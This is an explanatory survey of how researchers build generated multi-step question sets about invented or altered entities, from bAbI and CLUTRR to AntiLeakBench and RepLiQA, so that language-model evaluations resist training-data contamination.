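# Generated multi-step questions about invented entities as a defence against training-data contamination in language-model evaluation

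## What contamination is and what makes an entity fresh

Data contamination occurs when a language model's training data overlaps with a test in a way that lets the model score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Language models are trained on very large collections of text, much of it copied from the public web, which also holds many of the tests researchers use to compare models. A model may therefore answer correctly because it worked out the answer, or because the question or the fact behind it was in its training data. One defence is to generate new questions for every evaluation with a program that invents people and places, makes up facts about them, and links those facts into questions that take several steps to answer.

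Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and those weights store whatever the model can recall without help. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, the model reproduces an exact stretch of its training text. In factual memorisation, it learns the content and can express it in other words. For example, it can explain why cats see well in the dark after encountering the explanation only in an article about cat eyes. Most users want a model to memorise facts. Factual memorisation spoils a test only when the test is meant to measure something else, such as the ability to combine several facts, and the model can pass by recall alone.

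Language models are usually tested on static benchmarks, which are fixed and typically public sets of questions given to every model. Because the questions don't change, researchers can compare this year's models with last year's, but the questions also have years to end up in training data.

### Leaked items, known facts and practice questions

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of contamination, as *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, and the word covers at least three situations that need different remedies.

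Test-item leakage means that the test's own questions or answers were in the training data. For example, after Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from the public coding test HumanEval, it wrote out further problems from the test that were not in its prompt. The experiments in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) recovered 96% of the test this way, including the reference solutions.

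A test item can contaminate the training data without appearing there word for word. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls contamination exact when the same item is in both the training data and the test, and syntactic when the training data contain a version of the test item that differs only on the surface, through changed punctuation, a synonym, or a rephrasing that keeps the meaning. For example, the training data might contain a request for a Python function that checks whether a number is prime, while the test contains the same request preceded by a sentence about being a helpful code assistant. Researchers still disagree about whether syntactic contamination should count as contamination, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning in such cases. Chen and colleagues count it, which seems right for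 question answering because rewordings are common. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020) looked at Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and found that test questions with at least one paraphrase in the training questions had 2.8 on average.

With fact overlap, the questions are new, but the training data contained the facts that answer them. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mozart's date of birth. Even if the question is newly worded, a right answer doesn't show whether the model deduced the date, looked it up or remembered it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, measured how common this overlap is for nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pre-training corpus is public. For each question in Natural Questions and SQuAD (a reading test based on Wikipedia), they searched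 the corpus, kept the documents that contained the answer string, and had another language model check that the passage answered the question. They found answers for 66.2% of the Natural Questions items and 70.9% of the SQuAD items.

Training on the generator means training a model on other questions from the program that produces the test. Suppose a developer downloads a public generator, runs it a hundred thousand times and trains a model on the output. None of the test's questions or facts leak, but the model has now been trained on the test's phrasing, its document layout and the few ways its questions are structured.

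The closest controlled evidence that such practice raises scores comes from Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They split benchmarks in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, it rose by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Accuracy did not change on a benchmark related to MuSR, which fits their interpretation that the model had learned the benchmark more than the skill. However, this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scores close to chance on that benchmark. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* had reported a similar result for the much older GPT-2 Large, which often gained as much from training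 data in the same domain as from the test data itself.

Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) had already made some of these distinctions in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*. Their "raw text contamination", in which a model has seen the source text but not the labels, is close to fact overlap, and their "annotation contamination" covers leaked answers. They also consider a model that has seen the labels of a benchmark's training questions but not those of its test questions. Such a model can still be compared with others that used the same training questions, but it can't be said to have solved the task without practice. The same seems to hold when a generator produces the questions. *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) ranks four levels of contamination by severity, from derivative content up to full exposure of the questions with their labels, and notes that the vaguer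 levels are harder to detect.

### One question in two hops

Most generated question sets start from triples. A triple is one fact in the form subject, relation, object. Suppose a program invents a woman, Ruth Pellow, and stores two facts:

- Ruth Pellow, sister, Joan Pellow
- Joan Pellow, job, lock keeper

Joan Pellow is the object of one triple and the subject of the other, so the two triples form a knowledge chain. Each step along the chain is a hop, and the question "What is the job of the sister of Ruth Pellow?" takes two hops. Joan is the bridge entity, because the question does not name her but she must be identified to answer it. If the question named her, one triple would be enough to answer it.

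The program makes the question by filling the slots in a template, here "What is the RELATION of the RELATION of NAME?". A longer template gives a longer chain. Another template turns the triples into documents, with sentences such as "The job of Joan Pellow is lock keeper." The whole program is called the generator. It takes a random seed, a number that fixes all its random choices. The facts, documents, questions and answers it makes from one seed are together called an instance. PhantomWiki, for example, makes a small fictional world like this for each evaluation.

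### Closed book, open book and the score

How much a tester can learn from the question about Ruth Pellow depends on what the model receives with it. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the name "closed-book question answering" for the setting in which the model gets no documents and must answer from what it learned in training. A tester can also put the pages on Ruth and Joan into the prompt, the text that the model receives, perhaps among many irrelevant pages. The model then has to read the relevant pages and connect them.

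In the retrieval setting, the model answers from documents that a search system finds, so it can also fail because the search misses a document it needs. A search for "Ruth Pellow" easily finds Ruth's page, but it may miss Joan's page if that page never mentions Ruth. The model cannot complete the chain without Joan's page, however well it reads.

Scoring needs a rule for answers that are partly right. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper behind the reading test, uses two measures. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. With the formulas as *BOS Summary* (2026) sets them out, precision P is the number of shared words divided by the length of the model's answer, recall R is the same number divided by the length of the reference, and

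F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

usually multiplied by 100. If the reference is "lock keeper" and the model answers "a lock keeper on the canal", four words remain after the articles go, and two of them match. So P = 2/4, R = 2/2, and F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67, or 67. The measure has an awkward side: "shop keeper", which is simply wrong, shares one word of two and earns 50. Where a question has several right answers, as when someone has three friends, PhantomWiki applies the formula to whole answers instead of words, which removes this kind of accidental credit.

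### Why the weights cannot hold the answer

The case for invented entities is short. Suppose the generator draws the answer a at random from N equally likely candidates, after training has ended. The model's closed-book guess g depends only on the question and the weights, and neither carries any information about the draw. The chance of a match, summed over all candidates x, is then

P(g = a) = Σ P(g = x) · P(a = x) = (1/N) · Σ P(g = x) ≤ 1/N.

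Without the documents, even a larger or more capable model does no better than guessing, because it has nothing to infer the answers from. PhantomWiki draws each character's job from a list of more than 300, so a closed-book model that knew the list would still name the right job less than once in 300 tries. If some answers are more likely than others, the best accuracy that guessing can achieve is the frequency of the most common answer. If the same model scores well above this rate when given the documents, the improvement must come from the documents, since nothing else has changed.

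Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study the same situation under the name "arbitrary facts", where the right answer to each question is an independent random draw and no pattern in the data helps predict it. Their standard example is a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. They also explain that a tester should expect models to guess rather than leave answers blank, because most benchmarks give no points for "I don't know" and a wrong guess scores no worse.

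Experimental results roughly match the argument's prediction. A 1.9-billion-parameter version of nanochat, tested closed-book, answered 0.8% of Natural Questions items and 1.5% of SQuAD items correctly when Gu and colleagues found no answer in its training corpus. It answered 19.6% and 11.4% correctly when the answer was in the corpus. These items concern real facts rather than random draws, so the comparison only resembles the one the argument describes. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer comparison. Six models scored an F1 of about 20 on closed-book questions about real entities and almost exactly zero when the same questions used invented names.

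The argument depends most on the draw being random and independent of the question, a condition that real generators don't fully meet. PhantomWiki assigns surnames by family tree, so a question about Ruth Pellow's sister reveals the surname in the answer. Under word-level F1, guessing "Anna Pellow" would earn 50 points for the surname alone. "How many brothers does David have?" has only a few plausible answers. Facts that a language model makes up are even easier to guess, because they are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write documents about fictional events, then asked it every question "blind", without the document. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions it failed. This seems sensible for any generated set. Testers can measure the actual guessing rate with the closed-book score.

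A generated instance also has to stay out of later training data. Once published, it is a static benchmark, and models trained afterwards may have seen it. A new seed solves this, provided that new seeds produce new material. Chen and colleagues call overlap between two runs of a generator "collision" and propose reporting its rate.

Invented entities do not protect against training on other questions from the same generator. A model trained on a hundred thousand such questions has still seen no facts about Ruth Pellow, so its closed-book score stays at the guessing rate and shows no sign of contamination. With the documents in the prompt, however, it may score far higher than an equally capable model without that practice.

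Familiarity with a topic apparently also helps a model read a document about it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics with invented ones, and gave nine models the document along with each question. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine did worse on the invented version, by up to 15.7 points for one type of question. When they failed, they rarely gave the real-world answer, so plain recall does not explain the gap. A score on invented entities is therefore less affected by contamination, but it may understate how well the model reasons about things it knows.

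### New names, new facts and new combinations

An entity is fresh if the facts the test uses about it cannot have been in the training data, even if its name is ordinary. People also call questions "new" for other reasons, and the core argument does not cover all of these equally.

The simplest change is to rename real entities and keep the facts about them. SynthWorlds renames the actor Ryan Reynolds to Derek Veylan and his birthplace, Vancouver, to Metronis, but keeps the relations between them. The near-zero closed-book scores show that the new names prevent models from connecting the questions to what they have memorised. These scores do not rule out that a model given the documents could still recognise a familiar pattern of facts.

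New facts under an ordinary name fit the argument best. PhantomWiki's David is a farmer who watches birds. Any model's training data mention many other Davids, but those mentions don't help it answer questions about this one. A famous person's name can cause problems. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, put the names of 995 public figures into short texts about ordinary people and asked three commercial models to label each person's occupation, age and country from the text alone. The models always followed the text when it contradicted what they remembered. But when the text left the occupation out, one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for synthetic names. A generator that uses common names should therefore screen out famous ones, especially if some of its questions have no answer in the documents.

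A question that combines known facts in a new way does not involve a fresh entity. "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" may well appear nowhere in the training data, but the facts that he was born in Vancouver and that the city is named after George Vancouver surely do. New combinations guard against test-item leakage but not against fact overlap. Because of that overlap, models reach an F1 of about 20 on such questions without reading any documents.

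## 2015 to 2022: generated stories as tests of reasoning

Researchers generated questions about invented people well before they worried about contamination. In the mid-2010s, models learned a task mostly from the training questions supplied with it, so leaks from web text were a minor concern. Researchers built the first generated sets to control what each question required. A question from a school science exam may need common sense, grammar and several facts at once, so when a model fails it, nobody can tell which of these was missing. A program can generate questions that test one skill at a time.

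### Twenty small tests in a simulated world

Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 tasks from Facebook's AI laboratory, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. They compared the tasks to software tests. Each task checks one behaviour in the simplest way possible, so a failure points to a particular fault.

The generator simulates a small world like that of a text adventure game, typically with four people, six places and three objects. People walk around, pick things up, put them down and hand them over. Rules prevent impossible moves, such as people dropping objects they aren't holding. A run might begin with the commands "joe go playground; bob go office; joe get football". A simple grammar turns each command into a sentence, with synonyms such as "picked up" and "grabbed" for variety. Because the program tracks where everything is, it can generate the question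 "Where is the football?" and compute the answer.

That question takes two hops. One sentence links the football to Joe and another puts Joe in the playground, so Joe is the bridge entity. The first three bAbI tasks require one, two and three supporting facts. "Where is Mary?" needs only the latest sentence about Mary. "Where was the apple before the kitchen?" needs three facts: John picked up the apple, went to the office, and then went to the kitchen. The other tasks cover skills such as counting, negation and pronouns.

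The 2015 scores show how this design could expose a fault in a model. Each task had 1,000 training questions, 1,000 test questions and a pass mark of 95%. A Memory Network, which stores the sentences of a story and searches them for relevant facts, scored 100% with one supporting fact, 100% with two and 20% with three. It failed the three-fact task because it always looked up two facts. When Weston and colleagues let it look up a variable number, it scored 100% on that task too. An LSTM, which reads the story word by word, scored 50%, 20% and 20% on the same three tasks, but unlike the Memory Network, it was trained without the relevant sentences marked.

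The release also included a version in which shuffled words made the text unreadable to humans. A model that had learned the tasks only from the training questions should score about the same on both versions, while one that relied on outside knowledge of English should do worse on the shuffled version. Later comparisons between real and invented names use a similar approach.

A generated question doesn't always require the reasoning its designer intended. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) gave a model the right stories with randomly assigned questions. It still scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks. On the two-fact task it scored 86%, compared with 100% when it had the right questions. With the right questions and random stories it scored 17%, about what guessing among six places would give. So the model could apparently get many of the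 answers from the stories alone. On the three-fact task, it did better with random questions (60%) than with the right ones (39%).

### CLUTRR hides a family relation

Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), in *CLUTRR*, used invented families to test whether models could combine familiar rules in new ways. Their generator works in four steps:

1. It draws a random family with marriages and children, then applies a short list of rules, such as "a child's child is a grandchild", to fill in the other relations.
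2. It picks one relation as the answer, for example that Jim is Brett's grandson.
3. It works backwards, replacing that relation with two others that imply it: Boyd is Brett's son, and Jim is Boyd's son. It can then replace the first of these in the same way: Frank is Brett's son, and Boyd is Frank's brother. Each replacement makes the chain one step longer.
4. It turns the remaining facts into a story. Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd, who takes his son Jim to a baseball game.

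The model receives the story and the names Brett and Jim, and must choose the relation between them from 22 options. The answer is therefore a relation, whereas the answer to the question about Ruth Pellow's sister was the person or thing at the end of a chain of given relations. CLUTRR uses a pair of names instead of a written question because a question's wording can hint at its answer. *Introducing CLUTRR*, a plain-language account of the project, credits this precaution to Kaushik and Lipton's findings.

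To make the stories less mechanical than bAbI's, Sinha and colleagues paid crowd workers to write 6,016 short narratives for chains of up to three facts. The generator joins these narratives into longer stories and names the characters at random from a list of 300 common names, so the characters are new even though their names are ordinary.

Sinha and colleagues kept a fifth of the narratives out of training and used only those in the test. When the same narratives appeared in both training and test, models that read the text could compete with a graph attention network, which received the family facts directly as a graph. They fell well behind it when the narratives were unfamiliar. They had learned the training sentences more than how to read, which is a danger whenever developers train on a generator's output.

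#### Longer chains

In the main experiment, models were trained on chains of two to three steps or two to four steps, then tested on chains of up to ten. Every model's accuracy fell as the chains grew. Crowd workers with limited time also did worse on longer chains, solving 85% of two-step stories and 41% of six-step ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time solved all of them.

Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories*, report results for models that received the facts as structured triples and trained on two to four steps. At ten steps, the graph attention network scored 46%, the best graph-based model 62%, and a GRU, a recurrent network that read the triples one after another, 92%. However, Li and Minervini warn that such recurrent networks depend heavily on the order of the triples. A high score on long chains may therefore partly reflect a convenient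 input order, which a story does not always provide.

#### Extra facts

Sinha and colleagues also added facts that the answer did not require. Some formed an alternative route between people on the chain, some branched off to a dead end, and others concerned unconnected people. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for models trained on two- and three-step stories without these extra facts. BERT is a language model that Google had already trained on general text.

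| Extra facts in the test | Graph attention network, given the facts | LSTM with attention, given the story | BERT, given the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 58 | 37 |
| Alternative route | 24 | 76 | 28 |
| Dead end | 51 | 70 | 24 |
| Unconnected people | 80 | 49 | 24 |

The graph network's training stories had no alternative routes, and it did badly when one appeared. After training on stories with the same kind of addition, it scored 93% to 98%. The LSTM's improvement is more surprising, because unnecessary facts should not make a problem easier. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the extra sentences revealed people's genders, which helps a model choose between "grandson" and "granddaughter" without following the chain any better.

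### True, false and fictional categories

By 2022, the leading models were trained on much of the web. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, worried that such a model might retrieve an answer learned in training instead of reasoning, a problem known as fact overlap. They designed their generated dataset, PrOntoQA, partly to measure how much this mattered.

The PrOntoQA generator makes a chain of three to ten categories, each a subtype of the next, and gives some of them properties. It then assigns an individual to one category and asks whether a statement about that individual is true. For example, the model may be told that Fae is a cat, every cat is a carnivore, and no carnivore is herbivorous, then asked whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. To answer, the model has to follow the chain upward and ignore sentences that don't lead to the answer.

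The same kind of question comes in three versions. The true version uses real categories and agrees with the real world. The false version arranges real category names at random, which produces statements such as "All mammals are cats". The fictional version uses invented names such as "wumpus", so a model has no information about the categories from training, correct or incorrect.

Saparov and He tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on 400 questions for each combination of settings, giving eight solved examples before each question. Only the strongest model, a version of InstructGPT, did better than chance. It handled fictional chains of one and three hops well, but at five hops, with the sentences in the reverse of the order needed for the proof, only 54.5% of its proofs were correct. It did about as well or slightly worse on the false version. It did much better on the true version, where going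 from three hops to five did not lower its accuracy. Saparov and He explain that the model used prior knowledge, such as the fact that cats are mammals, to skip the sentences in between.

This was an early sign that real-world knowledge raises scores even when every necessary fact is in the prompt. Results were similar for the false and fictional versions, which suggests that familiar words helped little unless the facts were true. But the true questions came from only three hand-written hierarchies, while the program drew the others at random, so part of the advantage may come from the hierarchies themselves. SynthWorlds later measured the gap with matched real and renamed worlds.

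Another weakness of true-or-false questions is that guessing gives the right answer half the time on average. Saparov and He therefore had a program translate each sentence of the model's written reasoning back into logic and check it. In the five-hop fictional questions, 93.2% of the steps followed logically from the sentences given. Most failures began when the model reached a category with two possible continuations and took a valid step that did not lead to the answer. It then often failed to return to the correct path. Neither sampling 40 attempts at each proof nor showing the model examples of backtracking made a significant difference.

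In an early version of the questions, InstructGPT gave almost perfect true-or-false answers because the property in question appeared only once in the text, either with "not" or without it. The model could answer from that sentence alone, without following the chain. The generator now removes this shortcut by adding a sentence that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category.

### Publishing the program or its output

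A generated test can be released as a generator, which lets anyone make new questions, or as a fixed set of questions that is the same for everyone. HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which contain multi-step questions about real-world facts, are also public fixed sets. bAbI, CLUTRR and PrOntoQA were each released with both a generator and ready-made files.

Many researchers used the published files. Li and Minervini chose CLUTRR's because using them made it easier to compare results with earlier work. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) reports scores on two of the published files for models tuned with new data from the CLUTRR program. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) describes tests of a system on the original test stories and on 400 new ones that the researchers generated.

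CLUTRR is still in use, and its longer chains remained difficult for years. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5, when told to reason step by step without examples, solved 50% of two-step problems and 4% of ten-step ones, even with the relations given as symbols. *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) reports much higher scores for GPT-5.4, which has since been superseded. With one pass of written reasoning, it solved 89% of problems with two or three steps and 60% of those with eight to ten. Accuracy on the longer problems rose to 75% when a program corrected wrongly combined relations during the reasoning. On one version of the test, *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) places the strongest reasoning models above every other reported system without hand-written rules. The CLUTRR files have been public since 2019, so newer models may well have been trained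 on them. However, if GPT-5.4 had simply recalled the answers, its accuracy should not have depended so much on chain length.

Weston and colleagues had hoped that researchers would keep adding tasks to bAbI to defeat each new generation of models. Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) complain in *Dyna-bAbI* that the set instead remained largely static while the best models scored above 99% on the published tasks. Models could reach such scores without any leak of test questions, because the training and test files came from the same scripts and contained the same few patterns, which models could learn by training on the files as intended. Generating new stories with a different random seed would have left those patterns in place.

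Tamari and colleagues rebuilt the bAbI generator to combine skills that the original tasks had tested separately. A question might require a model both to track an object and to work out whom "he" refers to. They trained models on seven of the original tasks and tested them on new combinations of the same skills. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 26.7% for STM, then the best model designed for bAbI, and from 99.8% to 62.7% for T5, a general language model from Google.

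More training data of the old kind helped only a little. On the new 12-task mixtures, T5 scored 67.4% after training on the original files, and 72.2% after Tamari and colleagues more than tripled the number of questions. It reached 84.8% with about 25,000 examples from the new generator, which were more varied but numbered less than a quarter of the original set. On the seven-task mixtures, 17,000 varied examples raised its score to 95.8%, even though they left out some of the combinations in the test. The generator let testers find a weakness they had missed with the fixed files, but developers could also use it to remove that weakness with relatively few training examples.

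## 2023 and 2024: altering or updating real-world facts

By 2023, contamination had become a practical problem for multi-step questions about the real world. The best-known sets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, all draw on Wikipedia, which is in most language models' training data. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) later measured how many questions from these sets GPT-4o could answer from memory. Without any documents, it gave exactly the right answer to 41% of the HotpotQA questions, 35% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 27% of the MuSiQue questions. With the documents, it reached 69%, 72% and 51%.

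Researchers wanted to remove this advantage while keeping the text realistic. Some changed the facts in existing articles, and others waited for facts to change. One team paid people to write articles about things that don't exist, and another generated puzzles that didn't depend on facts.

### Changing the facts in existing articles

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to replace names and other key words in Wikipedia passages so that the passages were no longer true. They then translated the text into Chinese and back into English to change its wording, and searched the web to make sure that the altered facts did not appear there. A language model wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question about each passage, and people checked that the passage supported the answers. In one rewritten passage, Alice Brown coaches the Chinese national basketball team. One question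 is which position the team's coach, born in 1997, used to play. To answer it, the model being tested has to identify Brown first.

GPT-4 scored an F1 of 82.3 on a sample of HotpotQA questions, 62.8 on CofCA's two-hop questions and 53.5 on its four-hop ones. However, the 300 passages in the main set were chosen at random from Wikipedia and were unrelated to the HotpotQA questions, so the new questions may have been harder or less well written. For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues altered 300 passages from HotpotQA and used only two-hop questions. The table shows F1 before and after each step.

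| Model | Original passages | Key words replaced | Also translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 86.9 | 78.4 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 68.4 | 60.3 | 58.4 |

Every model lost points at both steps. The second loss is hard to explain by missing knowledge, because translation should change a passage's wording but not its facts. Either the models had benefited from recognising the original sentences, or the translation made the passages harder to read. The altered passages apparently also needed new questions, so even this comparison is not exact.

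CofCA also scores the reasoning steps separately. The model answers each two-hop question and the two one-hop questions that make it up, here "Which coach serves the team and was born in 1997?" and "Which position did Alice Brown play?" GPT-4 got all three right in 36.3% of cases. In another 8.0%, it answered the full question correctly but missed at least one step. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 13.3% and 17.7%, so it missed a step in more than half of the full questions it answered correctly. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary scores overstate how well models reason. Some of these missed steps may come from the scoring, though, since exact match marks "Messi" wrong when the reference answer is "Lionel Messi". GPT-4 more often got both steps right and the full question wrong, which happened in 12.3% of cases.

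#### One changed date

Altering one fact creates a consistency problem, because Wikipedia repeats facts and many facts depend on others. Suppose a program changes Lionel Messi's birth year from 1987 to 1997. His article now implies that he first played for Barcelona's senior team at age seven, and articles about his teammates and youth tournaments still fit the original year.

CofCA avoids most of this trouble by supplying only the altered passage with each question. The problem would be much worse in a retrieval setting, where a search could return both the altered article and an unaltered one, giving the question two defensible answers. To prevent this, a program would have to find and change every fact that depends on the altered one. Later methods don't need to find dependent facts. PhantomWiki invents a whole world at once, and SynthWorlds renames entities consistently.

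#### When the passage contradicts memory

An altered passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. A model that answers with the real-world fact has relied on its training instead of the passage. This is a different error from failing to connect two facts.

Fang and colleagues created such conflicts on purpose. They looked for questions that a model seemed to answer from memory, found the sentences that supported the answer, and had a model write several contradictory versions. They kept the version that appeared to clash most with the model's knowledge. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's exact-match score fell from 69% to 45%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 71% to 42%. With a replacement answer picked at random instead, GPT-4o scored 49% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 50%.

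Fang and colleagues regard the lower scores as more faithful. But replacing a known fact both removes the help that memory gave and makes memory a source of wrong answers, so a model could score lower on altered facts than on a topic it had never encountered. Models do fall back on memory. When Fang and colleagues left the documents alone and changed the HotpotQA questions so that the original answer should no longer fit, GPT-4o still gave that answer 18% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 40%. Wrong answers from memory can't explain every drop, since the models that Tighidet and colleagues tested on altered articles rarely gave the real-world answer when they failed. Rewriting can also unintentionally make questions easier. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 23% to 33% on the rewritten MuSiQue.

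### Waiting for the facts to change

A passage that is both true and new avoids the consistency problem. *LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) used research papers, BBC articles and descriptions of software projects from the first week of July 2023, after the training data of the tested models ended. A program looked for definitions, summaries, purposes, examples and predictions in each text and turned them into questions. It then replaced the sentence that held the answer with a placeholder such as "The reason to look at loss is explained here", so the model had to infer the answer from the rest of the passage. The week's texts yielded 6,899 questions.

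To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. Two older reading tests, BoolQ and QuAC, had perplexities close to those of Wikipedia text that developers commonly use for training. LatestEval's perplexities were at least as high as those of newly written Wikipedia text. People checked 783 of the automatically constructed questions and found that 4.5% had a reference answer that wasn't faithful to the passage, and 5.7% had become unanswerable once the program removed the key sentence. Models sometimes answered even the unanswerable questions correctly, for example by guessing what a technical term meant.

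New text often repeats old facts, however. An article from July 2023 may mention where a politician was born, and a newly posted exam problem may have circulated for years. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, therefore looked for facts that had themselves changed. They used Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples, many with start and end dates. Their program works as follows, with Messi's transfer as the example:

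1. It groups the triples that share a subject and a relation, such as "Lionel Messi, member of sports team", and sorts them by start date.
2. It looks for a new object after the model's cutoff. Paris Saint-Germain has given way to Inter Miami, so the new triple qualifies. A return to the previous club would not.
3. It fetches a version of Messi's Wikipedia article from after the transfer and checks that the summary mentions both him and Inter Miami.
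4. It fills a template: "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" A multiple-choice version offers the new club, the old club, an unrelated answer and "Unknown".
5. For a second hop, it looks for a triple that starts from Inter Miami and finds the coach, Gerardo Martino. The new question asks who coaches the team that Messi plays for, and the model receives the articles on Messi and Martino. Inter Miami is the bridge entity.

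The program can also add three, five or seven irrelevant articles. Nobody has to write or label anything, so testers can run the program again whenever a new model appears. Three graduate students checked 200 questions and judged about 97% of the answers correct.

Only the first fact in a chain has to be new. For example, one question asks where the footballer Kevin Luckassen's club has its headquarters. A model needs the article to learn that he transferred to UTA Arad, but it could then recall that the club is in Arad, Romania, or infer the city from the club's name.

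Most of the twelve models did worse on one-hop questions about facts from after their cutoffs. GPT-4o mini's scores, for example, were stable until its stated cutoff of October 2023 and then declined. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that contamination inflates scores on older facts. The multiple-choice results suggest a more specific cause. Over the period of the test, Mistral Nemo's share of correct answers fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, while its share of outdated answers rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. The model was given the right article and told to use it, so the loss seems to come largely from the conflict described above, in which the model's memory agrees with the article before the cutoff and contradicts it afterwards. Neither score shows how well the model would read about someone it knew nothing about.

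The second hop lowered scores less for strong models than for weak ones. Averaged over all periods, GPT-4o's F1 was 89.5 on one-hop questions and 85.9 on multi-hop ones, while LongChat, a much smaller open model, fell from 84.5 to 51.4. With seven irrelevant articles added, GPT-4o still scored 84.8 on the multi-hop questions, but Mistral Nemo dropped from 67.3 to 29.0.

In *MINTQA*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to chains of up to four hops. They compared copies of Wikidata from June 2021 and June 2024, treated triples found only in the later copy as new, and linked new and old triples into chains. They rejected any chain whose first and last entities were directly linked in the data, since a model could use that link as a shortcut. GPT-4o, tested closed-book, correctly answered 21% of the one-hop questions in this set, compared with 78% in a companion set that sorts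 facts by popularity instead of age.

Facts labelled "new" were not necessarily new to GPT-4o. Its training data run well into 2023, so it could have learned many facts from the first two years of the window. A triple may also be missing from the 2021 copy because no volunteer had entered it yet, even if the fact is a century old. This may account for some of GPT-4o's 21%.

### Paying people to invent articles

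For ServiceNow's *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), a contractor had 80 to 90 people in India write 17,954 articles about imaginary people, places and events. The articles are about a thousand words each and cover 17 topics, including cybersecurity news. Other workers wrote five questions per article but saw only a summary, so about a fifth of the questions can't be answered from the article. A good model should respond that the answer is missing. Each question concerns a single article, so RepLiQA tests reading more than the linking of facts.

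All 18 models tested scored better on TriviaQA, an older set based on real facts, than on RepLiQA, and Command R+ scored only about half as well on RepLiQA. The two sets differ in more than the novelty of their facts, so this gap alone proves little. The closed-book results are more informative, because taking away the documents barely affected scores on TriviaQA but led to poor scores on RepLiQA. Monteiro and colleagues also found that larger models were not reliably better at reading comprehension. GPT-3.5, for instance, beat GPT-4o on RepLiQA.

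People invent plausible things, so a model can sometimes guess the answers. One article describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University, and the model is asked which incident on 15 October 2023 showed the role of insiders in security breaches at educational institutions. The guess "a ransomware attack on a university" would contain four of the five words in the reference answer, not counting "a" and "the", giving a recall of 80%.

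Human writing is also expensive to repeat. The workers received 620 rupees per article between them, or about 11 million rupees for the whole set, whereas a program can generate a new set from a new seed. To keep the articles useful for longer, Monteiro and colleagues divided them into five parts and released one in June 2024, one in December 2024 and the others at two-month intervals until June 2025. They recommended that testers always use the latest part. They assumed that the first part might have leaked before its release, because they had sent it to outside companies that ran the models. They acknowledged that the schedule could only delay leakage. All five parts have now been public for well over a year, so RepLiQA is now a static benchmark.

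### Generating puzzles without facts

*DyVal* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) creates new problems during testing. Its program generates a random graph, turns it into text and computes the answer. In an arithmetic problem, the graph is a tree. The lowest nodes hold numbers from 1 to 10, and each higher node applies an operation such as addition to the nodes below it. The text describes the nodes one by one, and the model being tested must find the value at the top. Other versions are logic puzzles or questions about whether one point in a network can reach another. A tester can make the problems harder by adding levels or irrelevant links.

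A repeat is very unlikely. If a tree has a operation nodes with k possible operations, and b starting numbers with n possible values, the chance that two trees of the same shape are identical is

P = 1 / (kᵃ · nᵇ).

A four-level tree with two branches at each node has seven operation nodes and eight starting numbers. If there are six possible operations for each node and ten possible values for each number, the chance that two randomly generated trees are identical is about 1 in 28 trillion. Zhu and colleagues give a smaller figure. The models phi-1.5, WizardMath and Xwin, whose developers had reported large gains on public benchmarks, did poorly on these problems.

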